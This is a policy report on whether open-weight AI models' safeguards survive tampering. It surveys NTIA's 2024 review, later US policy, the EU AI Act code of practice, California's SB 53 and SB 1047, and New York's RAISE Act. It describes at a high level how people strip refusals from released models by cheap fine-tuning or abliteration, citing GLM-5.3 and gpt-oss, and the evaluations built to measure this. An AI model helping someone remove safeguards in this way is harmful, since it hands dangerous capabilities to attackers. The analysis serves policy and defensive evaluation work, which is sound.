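GLM-5.3 comes closer. Z.ai said the protections it added before release included training the model to reject malicious tasks, and other people removed the refusals within days. But Z.ai does not seem to have claimed that the refusals would survive tampering, and it is unclear how much they influenced its decision to release the model.

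Other people's descriptions of a release can also create false assurance. Zhang writes that OpenAI was "assessing the tamper resistance" of gpt-oss before publishing it, but OpenAI's main tests measured how dangerous the model was without its refusals. A reader who saw only Zhang's description might conclude that the safeguards had withstood an attack.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because developers disclose little about how they make release decisions. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), published shortly before gpt-oss, found no public sign that developers of leading open-weight models rigorously tested what their models could do with the safeguards removed. The danger is likely to grow as models become more capable. Meta's framework already allows the company to release a model it has rated high risk if safeguards lower the rating, so a mistaken durability result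 could determine whether Meta releases the weights.

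## What have government reviews concluded about removable safeguards?

The main official reviews agree that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models, but none has recommended a general halt to releases for that reason. In 2024, an American agency advised the government to watch for danger and keep the option of restricting weights later. The next administration chose to promote open models instead. A 2026 international review stressed testing before release.

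### The NTIA report

In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public about models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, received 332 comments and held two public events. It published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024.

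The order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards, so officials already assumed an attacker might remove them.

NTIA wrote that people can fine-tune away an open model's safeguards and share the result freely, "ultimately limiting the value of mitigation techniques". It noted that fine-tuning takes far less skill and computing power than training a new model. It found that the protections a company can add to a hosted model do not work reliably once the weights are public. It thought weakening a model's dangerous abilities before release might help, but said little was known about how well different safeguards worked.

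These conclusions came mostly from public comments and existing research, a year before *Deep Ignorance* provided its evidence on data filtering. NTIA also warned that experiments on open weights can reveal new ways to attack closed models, a concern that Bengio and colleagues share.

### What counted as added risk

For NTIA, a risk was marginal only if it met three conditions:

- It is greater when the weights are public than when they are closed.
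- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
- Future open models would add it to what existing open models already make possible.

Safeguard removal matters most for the first condition. If jailbreaking a closed model were as easy as altering an open one, publishing the weights would add little risk of misuse. NTIA said it was unclear how large the difference was for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also cautioned that releasing an unsafe open model does not become wise just because equally unsafe systems exist.

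In 2024, NTIA found little evidence of danger that met all three conditions. It wrote that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with such weapons than the internet did. In computer security, it thought phishing and similar deception might cause the largest near-term increase in risk.

Both judgements are now dated. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. GLM-5.3 can turn known software flaws into working exploits. NTIA based its advice on the evidence available in July 2024, so anyone who cites the report against restrictions today also needs newer evidence.

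### When NTIA would consider restrictions

NTIA considered restricting access to model weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring because the evidence was not enough to show that restrictions were justified or to rule out that they would be in the future.

The review gave several arguments against restricting weights. Restrictions could slow research, including research on safety, and push investment and talent abroad. They would also achieve little if developers in other countries kept publishing comparable models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have found it does for open-source software.

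Under NTIA's plan, the government would keep a list of specific risks, each with measurable indicators, thresholds and possible responses. If an indicator crossed its threshold, officials would consider acting, but they would consider restricting weights only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Restrictions could range from a compulsory staged release to a ban on publication.

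NTIA illustrated this with the risk that AI helps someone in the United States make a weapon. The two indicators were how much training a person would need to make the weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials were to get. The table shows officials' possible responses. "Models" means restricting access to certain classes of model, "materials" means restricting physical supplies, and "fine-tuning" means controls on customers' fine-tuning of closed models.

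| Source of materials | Average adult | Hobbyist or bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
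| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

NTIA meant the table only as an example of how officials might decide, but it shows how a durable safeguard could change the outcome. If the materials are lightly regulated and an altered model could guide a hobbyist through making the weapon, officials would consider restricting such models. They would take no action if the developer had instead filtered the training data so well that, even after tampering, only someone with a doctorate could succeed.

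Such testing works only if the testers try to remove the safeguards. NTIA suggested starting with red-teaming, which means probing a model as an adversary would, but did not specify that testers should fine-tune the model first.

### What became of the monitoring

NTIA recognised that its approach might produce evidence for a restriction only after the release it should have prevented, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. It therefore wanted officials to study leading closed models as an early warning, and to set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights become public. It also wanted them to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. Restrictions work best during that time, because nobody can recall an ability once a public model has it.

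The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models now trail closed ones by four to seven months in computer security. NTIA's review took nine months from the executive order to publication. If officials began a review of that length when a closed model first showed a dangerous ability, they would probably finish after an open model had it too. Monitoring would be much more useful if officials had already agreed on thresholds and responses.

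NTIA left it to experts to set the thresholds later and warned that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. It is unclear whether any agency created the list of risks that NTIA had proposed.

CAISI continues some of this work in another form. It tests open-weight models and estimates how far they trail closed ones, which roughly measures how much time there is to prepare before open models catch up. But without published thresholds, its results do not show whether a model such as GLM-5.3 is dangerous enough for the government to consider restrictions.

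### The turn to promotion

The Trump administration was much more favourable to open models in its *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. It wrote that they had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research. It also said they benefited startups, researchers and organisations that cannot send sensitive data to a company running a closed model. It described the decision whether to release a model as "fundamentally up to the developer".

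The plan gave NTIA the new task of helping to persuade small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. It also recommended giving startups and academics better access to computing power. Its section on open models does not discuss the removal of safeguards. Elsewhere, the administration proposed a research programme on controlling AI systems and making them resistant to attack. That programme could include tamper resistance, but the administration's stated reason for it was that defence and other high-stakes users need predictable systems.

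Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open models unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the United States had shared. It also said the Biden administration had seemed less friendly to open models. The two administrations' immediate policies differed less than this suggests, since NTIA under Biden had also advised against restricting weights and had recommended subsidies and other support for openness. The larger change was that the government no longer described a process for deciding when restrictions might become necessary.

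### Washington's deliberations in 2026

In late April 2026, NCITE, the counterterrorism research consortium, showed House members abliterated models, whose safeguards had been removed. According to WXXI News, Representative Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said he was frightened by "how readily available some of this content or software is". He said it was on "kind of the black market", although Hugging Face openly lists thousands of such models. The demonstration was not a formal hearing, and it is unclear whether it led to any legislation.

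In June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either of two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. A developer could not disable a model this way after publishing its weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

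The release of Kimi K3 in July led officials to consider acting against Chinese open models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused its developer, Moonshot, of distilling an American model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban specific models on national security grounds. The Decoder's later article *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* lists other options that the newspaper's sources described, including a trade blacklist and barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers. After the technology industry objected, the administration dropped these ideas for the time being and focused on making American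 models more competitive.

This dispute was mostly about trade and the alleged theft of technology. None of the reported measures would have made a safeguard harder to remove or recalled copies that people already had. For example, banning cloud companies from dealing with Moonshot would not by itself stop an attacker from renting processors to run a downloaded Moonshot model.

*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called for mandatory safety testing of the most advanced models. Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would vet models with advice from industry.

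### The August exemption

The Trump administration decided to leave open-weight models out of its testing programme. In June the president signed an order inviting companies to submit their most advanced models for government review before release, and on 4 August officials explained the details to American AI companies in a closed meeting. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt, and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that American ones would be too. Together, the reports suggest that all open-weight models would be exempt. Both rely on unnamed sources, and the White House did not intend to publish the framework.

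According to Xinhua, the programme would apply to closed American models with the most advanced hacking and cyber defence abilities. It would therefore leave out open models, whose developers, unlike those of closed models, cannot correct a safeguard after release. Open models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply, but the review would come too late if officials noticed the improvement only after a model was published.

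There is a case for the exemption. Closed models usually gain dangerous abilities first, so testing them gives some warning of what open models will soon be able to do, and NTIA had recommended this approach. These tests cannot show, however, whether a particular open model's safeguards survive tampering, or what that model can do without them. A voluntary American programme also has little influence over Chinese developers. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" going through the process.

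By mid-October the US government had not put Chinese open-model companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of technical defences against distillation, bans on government purchases and support for American competitors. A purchasing ban could keep a risky model out of government offices, but it would not stop anyone else from downloading and altering it.

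### The international review

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, gives the broadest official account of the evidence. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, including China, the European Union and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. The panel gave technical feedback and did not endorse any policy, so its involvement suggests wide agreement only on the facts.

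Bengio and colleagues conclude that safeguards are much easier to remove from open models than from closed ones, and they also warn about irreversibility and accumulating marginal risk. They identify how well measures against misuse work in practice as a key gap in the evidence, partly because it is still difficult to test a safeguard's strength reliably.

Their account of gpt-oss could easily lead readers to misunderstand such tests. They write that major developers are adopting techniques to make models tamper-resistant, and cite as an example OpenAI's finding that maliciously fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss stayed below its High capability threshold. But OpenAI was measuring what the model could do without its refusals, so the finding is not evidence that any safeguard survived.

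The review also covers the theft of closed models' weights. A thief could remove the safeguards just as they could with an open model, and would probably have a more capable model to misuse. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but thought security at some companies might not withstand sophisticated attackers. Durable safeguards could therefore be valuable even to developers that keep their weights closed.

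### Why the advice differs

The reviewers differ most over what governments should do while the evidence is incomplete. NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk before any restriction on weights. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting can leave society exposed. They make no specific policy recommendations but write that developers "should not release models without evaluating risks", and that evaluations should account for attackers who fine-tune the model. The UK AI Security Institute's guidance to developers similarly favours audits that let outsiders alter the weights.

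Testing is easier to justify than a ban because nobody has to know beforehand that a model is dangerous. But its drawbacks include delay and a burden on smaller developers. A test also achieves little unless someone is prepared to act on a bad result.

Reviewers' conclusions also depend on how much weight they give to the benefits of openness. Bengio and colleagues say that these benefits may outweigh the risks for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. The *AI Action Plan* lists similar benefits without limiting them to such models. A startup adapting a model for customer service gains from openness whether the model is weak or highly capable, but an altered copy of a more capable model could do more harm. Arguments based on the benefits of earlier, weaker models therefore may not hold for the most capable new ones.

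The American reviews respond to foreign competition in different ways. NTIA observed that restrictions at home would fail if foreign developers kept publishing, and concluded that the United States should seek international agreement on their scope. The Trump administration wanted American open models to lead the world. The companies behind the July 2026 letter warned that restrictions would drive more users to Chinese systems, according to *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026). This is a reasonable objection to a ban that applies only to American developers, but a weaker objection to testing, since a developer whose model passes can still publish it after a short delay.

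## Do current laws require safeguards that survive modification?

The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York do not require developers to prove that a safeguard survives modification. EU law comes closest, because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes the risks from people who remove safeguards by fine-tuning. California's law, and New York's from January 2027, mainly require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it.

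A law could impose any of three duties:

- **A duty to assess removal.** The developer has to find out how easily people can remove the safeguards and what the altered model could then do.
- **A duty to mitigate removal.** The developer has to bring the risk from altered copies down to an acceptable level, by whatever means.
- **A duty to prove tamper resistance.** The developer has to show that the safeguard itself withstands a stated amount of tampering.

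A developer could meet the duty to assess even if its assessment finds that the model's refusals can be removed within ten minutes. It could meet the duty to mitigate without any durable safeguard, either by keeping the weights closed or by releasing a model that would be acceptable even with its refusals removed. A strict duty to prove tamper resistance would block the release of even such a model.

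### Open-weight models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Offering the model for download counts as placing it on the market, even if the company is based outside the EU. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

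Providers of open-source models don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, write separate documentation for companies that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. To qualify for these exemptions, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model without paying.

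These exemptions do not apply to models with "systemic risk", which covers serious effects on public health, safety, security or society from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can add other models. A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model lacks the abilities of the most advanced ones. Training the model to refuse requests is unlikely to support that argument, because it leaves most of the abilities in place.

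A provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and must assess and mitigate the risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's summary of these duties includes no exception for open weights, but it doesn't mention fine-tuning attacks.

### The code's wording on fine-tuning attacks

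The detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and which companies may choose to sign. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. Signing helps a company demonstrate compliance, although the drafters state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of it. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that its own approach is adequate. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*).

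Under Measure 5.1 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in full from the Future of Life Institute, signatories commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they plan to release and distribute the model. In an accompanying statement, the drafters say they expected the chapter to concern only 5 to 15 companies.

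An open-weight developer might read the last part as lowering the standard for open releases. If no safeguard can withstand fine-tuning for long, "sufficiently robust" might mean only as robust as current methods allow. The last part could also be read as raising the standard, because an open release gives everyone the access needed for a fine-tuning attack.

The second reading fits the rest of the code better. The code is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Signatories also commit to releasing a model only if the risks are acceptable, and to allowing a safety margin in case people circumvent or deactivate safeguards. A developer that used the best available method and still found the risk unacceptable could not justify a release by saying that nobody else had a better method.

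Several other commitments amount to a duty to assess removal:

- Signatories consider "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a possible source of risk.
- They test models at least as skilfully as the relevant attackers would, with fine-tuning as one of the methods, and give testers the version with the fewest safeguards.
- They report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.
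- They also report the limitations of each safeguard and the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold.

A signatory has to test a safeguard more thoroughly the more its case for release relies on that safeguard. It has little reason to measure how well a model's refusals survive modification if the model would be acceptable without them. But if the model is acceptable only because the signatory filtered its training data, the signatory has to try to undo the effects of the filtering and estimate how likely it is to become less effective. The duty to mitigate then comes close to a duty to prove tamper resistance, although the code sets no minimum number of training steps or amount of attacker spending that a safeguard must withstand.

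It also leaves signatories to set their own limits on acceptable risk and justify them to the AI Office. Two companies could therefore get the same result from a fine-tuning test and reach different decisions, and the Office would have to judge whether each company's limit was reasonable.

### How to comply when no safeguard is known to hold

A developer that assumes people will remove every refusal still has roughly four ways to publish weights and comply with the code.

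The simplest approach is to show that the model is acceptable without safeguards. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning test of gpt-oss is close to what this would require. The developer would also need a safety margin to account for attackers who do better than its testers and for improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment.

If the model fails that test, the developer could remove the dangerous knowledge and test again. The code lists filtering training data as an example of a safeguard, although it does so for undesirable behaviour, not biology. A developer that filtered out biological knowledge, as in *Deep Ignorance*, would have to repeat the fine-tuning attack on its own model.

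A developer could also delay releasing the weights. The code's examples include limiting a model to vetted users and not publishing the weights "initially". The developer would still have to show that the risk had become acceptable by the time it released them.

The last option is to keep the weights closed and rely on filters and monitoring, but the developer then has to keep protecting the weights from theft. Under the code, this duty ends when the weights become public, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

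That exception is based on marginal risk, since stealing a model adds little risk if a better one is free to download. The code limits this reasoning more for release decisions. A developer can skip some steps, such as outside evaluation, if its model is at least as safe as a reference model, but it must know the reference model well enough to have assessed that model itself. Access to a rival's weights would rarely be enough for that. A developer might use one of its own earlier open models, but comparing an open release with a closed model would ignore the main difference between them. The fact that another company has already published an equally dangerous model is therefore not a complete defence under the code.

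### Who answers for an altered copy

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when a person who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. According to the Commission's FAQ, the modifier becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Even then, the modifier has to document only the changes and the new training data.

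Removing safeguards takes far less than a third of the original training compute. *Deep Ignorance* trained a model on 550 billion tokens and attacked it with 305 million, about 0.06% as many. A third would have been about 183 billion. Anthropic's researchers spent about 2,200 GPU-hours removing GLM-5.3's refusals. Even if every GPU performed 10^15 operations per second, that is about 8 × 10^21 operations. For a model just above the EU's 10^25 threshold, a third of the training compute would be about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, more than 400 times as much.

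A person who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result will therefore almost never become its provider under the AI Act, so the Act's duties to test the model and reduce its risks do not pass to that person, even though they made it more dangerous. Criminal law still applies to anyone who uses the modified model in an attack.

The threshold is high because the Commission wants most people who adapt models to be free of these obligations. A translator who fine-tunes a model for Basque should not have to write a risk assessment. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk, since the translator may use more of it than someone who removes the model's refusals through abliteration.

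This leaves the original developer as the only party with a duty to consider safeguard removal, and that duty applies mostly before release. After release, signatories of the code commit to gathering information about how people use the model, for example by monitoring software repositories and public forums. For an open-weight model, a developer could search Hugging Face for altered copies and test the popular ones. Signatories also commit to making it easier for people who modify the model to report serious incidents.

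A developer has to update its report to the AI Office if it learns something that undermines its case for release, such as an unexpectedly easy way to remove a safeguard that the case relied on. A developer that had assumed from the start that the model's refusals would fail would have nothing to correct.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The power to evaluate matters most for tamper resistance, because officials could fine-tune a model to check whether the developer's account of the risk is correct.

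The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company facing a fine could argue that "mitigate" does not cover what other people do to its model. That argument looks weak, because the EU's definition of systemic risk covers a model's reasonably foreseeable effects, and a company can easily foresee that people will remove its model's refusals.

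### California's SB 53

In September 2025 California adopted a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A smaller company that trains such a model has to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses, but doesn't have to publish a risk assessment.

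The law has no exemption for publishing a model's weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes an open-weight release well.

A large developer has to publish a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous abilities, applies safeguards and reviews whether those safeguards are adequate before deployment. Deploying an open-weight model includes handing it over for modification, so an adequate review should consider the effects of modification, but the law doesn't explicitly require this. A developer could comply by describing and following a process that tests only the released version.

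Even so, a developer's own promises become enforceable. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can pursue. For example, suppose Meta published a model above the computing threshold and its risk was rated acceptable on the basis of refusals that users could remove. California could argue that Meta had broken its own rule about realistic attacks. Meta could avoid this by weakening the rule first, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

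SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. This could discourage developers from exaggerating how durable their safeguards are. A developer that called its safeguards tamper-resistant when it knew its own testers had removed them would risk violating the law. A developer that relied in good faith on published research that later proved wrong, such as the first claims for TAR, would probably not be liable, because the law exempts statements that were honest and reasonable at the time.

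California's definition of catastrophic risk affects how developers can assess altered copies of a model. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. When assessing this risk, developers may leave out information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". This exception covers information already in textbooks, but not information that only a rival's open model would reveal.

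After release, a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state. These incidents include death or injury resulting from unauthorised modification of a model's weights. Death or injury caused by removing a model's refusals would not seem to qualify if the model was released under the MIT licence, which authorises modification, but it might if the licence forbids removing them. A developer with a stricter licence could therefore have a wider duty to report, although harm from a catastrophic risk counts under either licence.

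A person who alters a model has no duties under SB 53 unless they are also a frontier developer. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to train a frontier model. An ordinary fine-tuning job uses far less computing power than that.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in 2025, excerpted by Counsel Stack, would have required large developers to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and prohibited some deployments. A regulator could have argued that refusals anyone can remove in minutes are not appropriate safeguards for a dangerous open-weight model.

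Legislators then repealed that text through an amending act from the New York State Senate and replaced it with a version that resembles California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new version applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The legislators still wrote that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, but this is a statement of intent.

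*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, as published by Public.Law, requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles thresholds and safeguards, whereas California's law requires a description of how the developer "approaches" them. A company that publishes weights could find it hard to give a detailed account without saying whether it tests fine-tuned copies, but saying that it does not would meet the requirement.

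New York also created an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee the law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law, 2026), the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day the company fails to file or to correct false information. The Act has a section on rulemaking authority, so the requirements may become more specific.

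| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered by the main safety duties | Presumed above 10^25 operations; others if the Commission adds them | Above 10^26 operations, from developers with over $500 million in revenue | Above 10^26 operations, from large developers, with a link to New York |
| Effect of publishing weights | No exemption for models with systemic risk | No exemption; counts as deployment | Much as in California |
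| Duty to assess removal | Yes for signatories of the code; only in general terms in the Act | Only if the developer's framework includes it | Only if the framework includes it, but in more detail |
| Duty to mitigate removal | Yes, if altered copies would make the risk unacceptable | Only as far as the framework promises | Only as far as the framework promises |
| Duty to prove tamper resistance | No, though close to it if the case for release relies on a safeguard | No | No |
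| When a modifier takes on duties | More than a third of the original computation | Training on the scale of a frontier model | Probably as in California |

California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, began in 2025 as a proposal for private organisations to certify AI models and for certified developers to receive some protection in injury lawsuits. Such a scheme would be relevant to altered copies if certifiers had to test the safeguards by attacking them, or if developers remained protected after somebody else removed the safeguards. It is unclear whether the final law includes either provision, or whether Illinois's SB 315 adds any duty that covers altered copies.

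### A model that fails after fine-tuning

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to publish the weights under the Apache licence. Under the company's framework, a model is too dangerous if it gives useful answers to more than 20% of a set of questions about biological weapons. The model gives useful answers to 2% of them in the form the company plans to release, and to 45% after $3,000 of fine-tuning.

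In the EU, the company could not rely on the 2%. If it had signed the code, it would have to test the model as a relevant attacker would, and many attackers can spend $3,000. At 45%, the risk is unacceptable by the company's own standard, so it would have to keep the weights closed or change the model. Suppose it trains a new version on filtered data, and this version answers 8% after the same attack and 19% after one costing $100,000. Both results are below the limit, but the second is only one percentage point below it, and a better attack could easily close that gap. The company would have to explain to the AI Office why that margin was enough, or why no relevant attacker would spend $100,000.

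In California, whether the company could publish the model depends on how it wrote its framework. If the 20% limit applies to fine-tuned copies, publishing the original model would break the framework and could cost the company up to $1 million per violation. If the limit applies only to the model as released, the company could publish it. It would have to summarise its risk assessments honestly, and it could not describe the model as safe from misuse while knowing about the 45% figure. New York would probably treat the company similarly from January 2027. The EU's maximum fine would be far higher, at 3% of the company's revenue, or $60 million.

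If the company had trained the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, only the EU's rules would apply. A model trained with that much compute could be just as dangerous if its developer had trained it efficiently or focused the training on biology.

Now suppose the company publishes the original model because its testers tried only prompts, and a stranger uploads a fine-tuned copy a week later. The stranger has no duties as a provider in the EU or as a frontier developer in California. If the company had signed the code, it would have broken its commitment to test the model properly. The Commission could fine the company for failing to assess the risk and require it to stop distributing the weights. If someone then used the copy to kill a person, a signatory would have ten days to report the death after learning that its model was involved, but it might never find out if the copy ran on a private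 computer.

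## Should proof of tamper resistance be required before release?

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing any of their largest models if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or an altered copy would cause a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The dispute over the bill raised most of the questions a regulator would have to settle before requiring durable safeguards for release.

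### What SB 1047 asked of developers

The final text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It concerned "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Removing safeguards counted as a modification. A developer had to:

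- write a safety plan before training, including a test of whether altered copies would pose an unreasonable risk
- record its pre-release tests in enough detail for others to repeat them
- take reasonable care to add safeguards that would stop the model and altered copies from causing critical harm
- review its safeguards every year and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor

A developer doesn't need a durable safeguard if its model would be harmless without one. But if the model is dangerous without its refusals, the developer would struggle to justify publishing the weights, because it can easily foresee that people will remove the refusals.

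An earlier version of California's SB 1047 was stricter. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a model had a "hazardous capability" even if the capability appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model. Developers could get an exemption from some duties by ruling out such capabilities before training. The AI Alliance, in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, called this requirement "nearly impossible to meet", since fine-tuning can add almost anything to a model. The objection was sound, because the bill set no limit on what the experts could spend.

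Other critics doubted that anyone could certify how strangers would use a model. A joint letter from Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI (Mozilla, 2024) compared this to guaranteeing that nobody will write a ransom note with a word processor. The comparison is weak for the most dangerous uses, because a model, unlike a word processor, might give a would-be poisoner a great deal of expertise. Meta complained that Wiener was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. That complaint was more persuasive because developers had no agreed test to pass.

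Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* concluded that a company like Meta might be able to comply only by keeping its weights closed. Meta's largest model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations and was exempt, but its successors might not have been. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied that if the bill stopped a company from releasing a model's weights, those weights should not have been released.

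### The amendments and the veto

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Calvin explains the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance". They would be liable for an altered copy only if their own model had materially helped to cause the harm. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties as a developer. Consumer Watchdog noted that the original developer would remain responsible for such modifications.

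The final wording was also confusing. Its definition of a modified copy included fine-tuned versions only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy whose refusals somebody had removed with $1,000 of fine-tuning, but included one altered by abliteration, which uses no additional training data. The difference might not have mattered much, because developers still had to assess the risks of all modifications, but a court could have needed years to settle what the definition covered.

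Some supporters thought Wiener had conceded too much to open-weight developers. Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* criticised earlier amendments and pointed out that a developer can easily add precautions that are "trivial to undo".

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, rejected the bill for a different reason. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and said this could give the public "a false sense of security". He did not mention open weights or altered copies, so his veto left open whether a state should hold developers responsible for safeguards that people can remove.

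### The tiers in Beyond the Binary

*Beyond the Binary*, by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, would make a model's permitted level of openness depend on demonstrated safety. It describes four broad options, though it does not number them:

| Access | Intended for |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | Most models |
| Vetted researchers can download the weights | Frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value |
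| Researchers use the model in a controlled environment, without the weights | Research on models too risky for wider access |
| No release | Models that cannot be released safely |

The researchers set no thresholds and do not specify the evidence needed for each option. They want government AI institutes to work these out with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. One format they suggest is the safety case, which the UK AI Security Institute has promoted. In a safety case, a developer makes a precise claim, presents evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claim. For a filtered model, the claim might be that nobody can restore its knowledge of dangerous viruses for less than $100,000, and the evidence would be the results of attacks costing up to that amount.

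For now, the scheme relies mainly on controlling who gets the weights, and durable safeguards have a limited role. The researchers see promise in TAR, unlearning and Deep-Lock, but describe all three as early-stage. Deep-Lock would encrypt a model's parameters so that only people with a key could modify it. The researchers also suggest that better ways of tracing copies could eventually allow developers to release more capable models.

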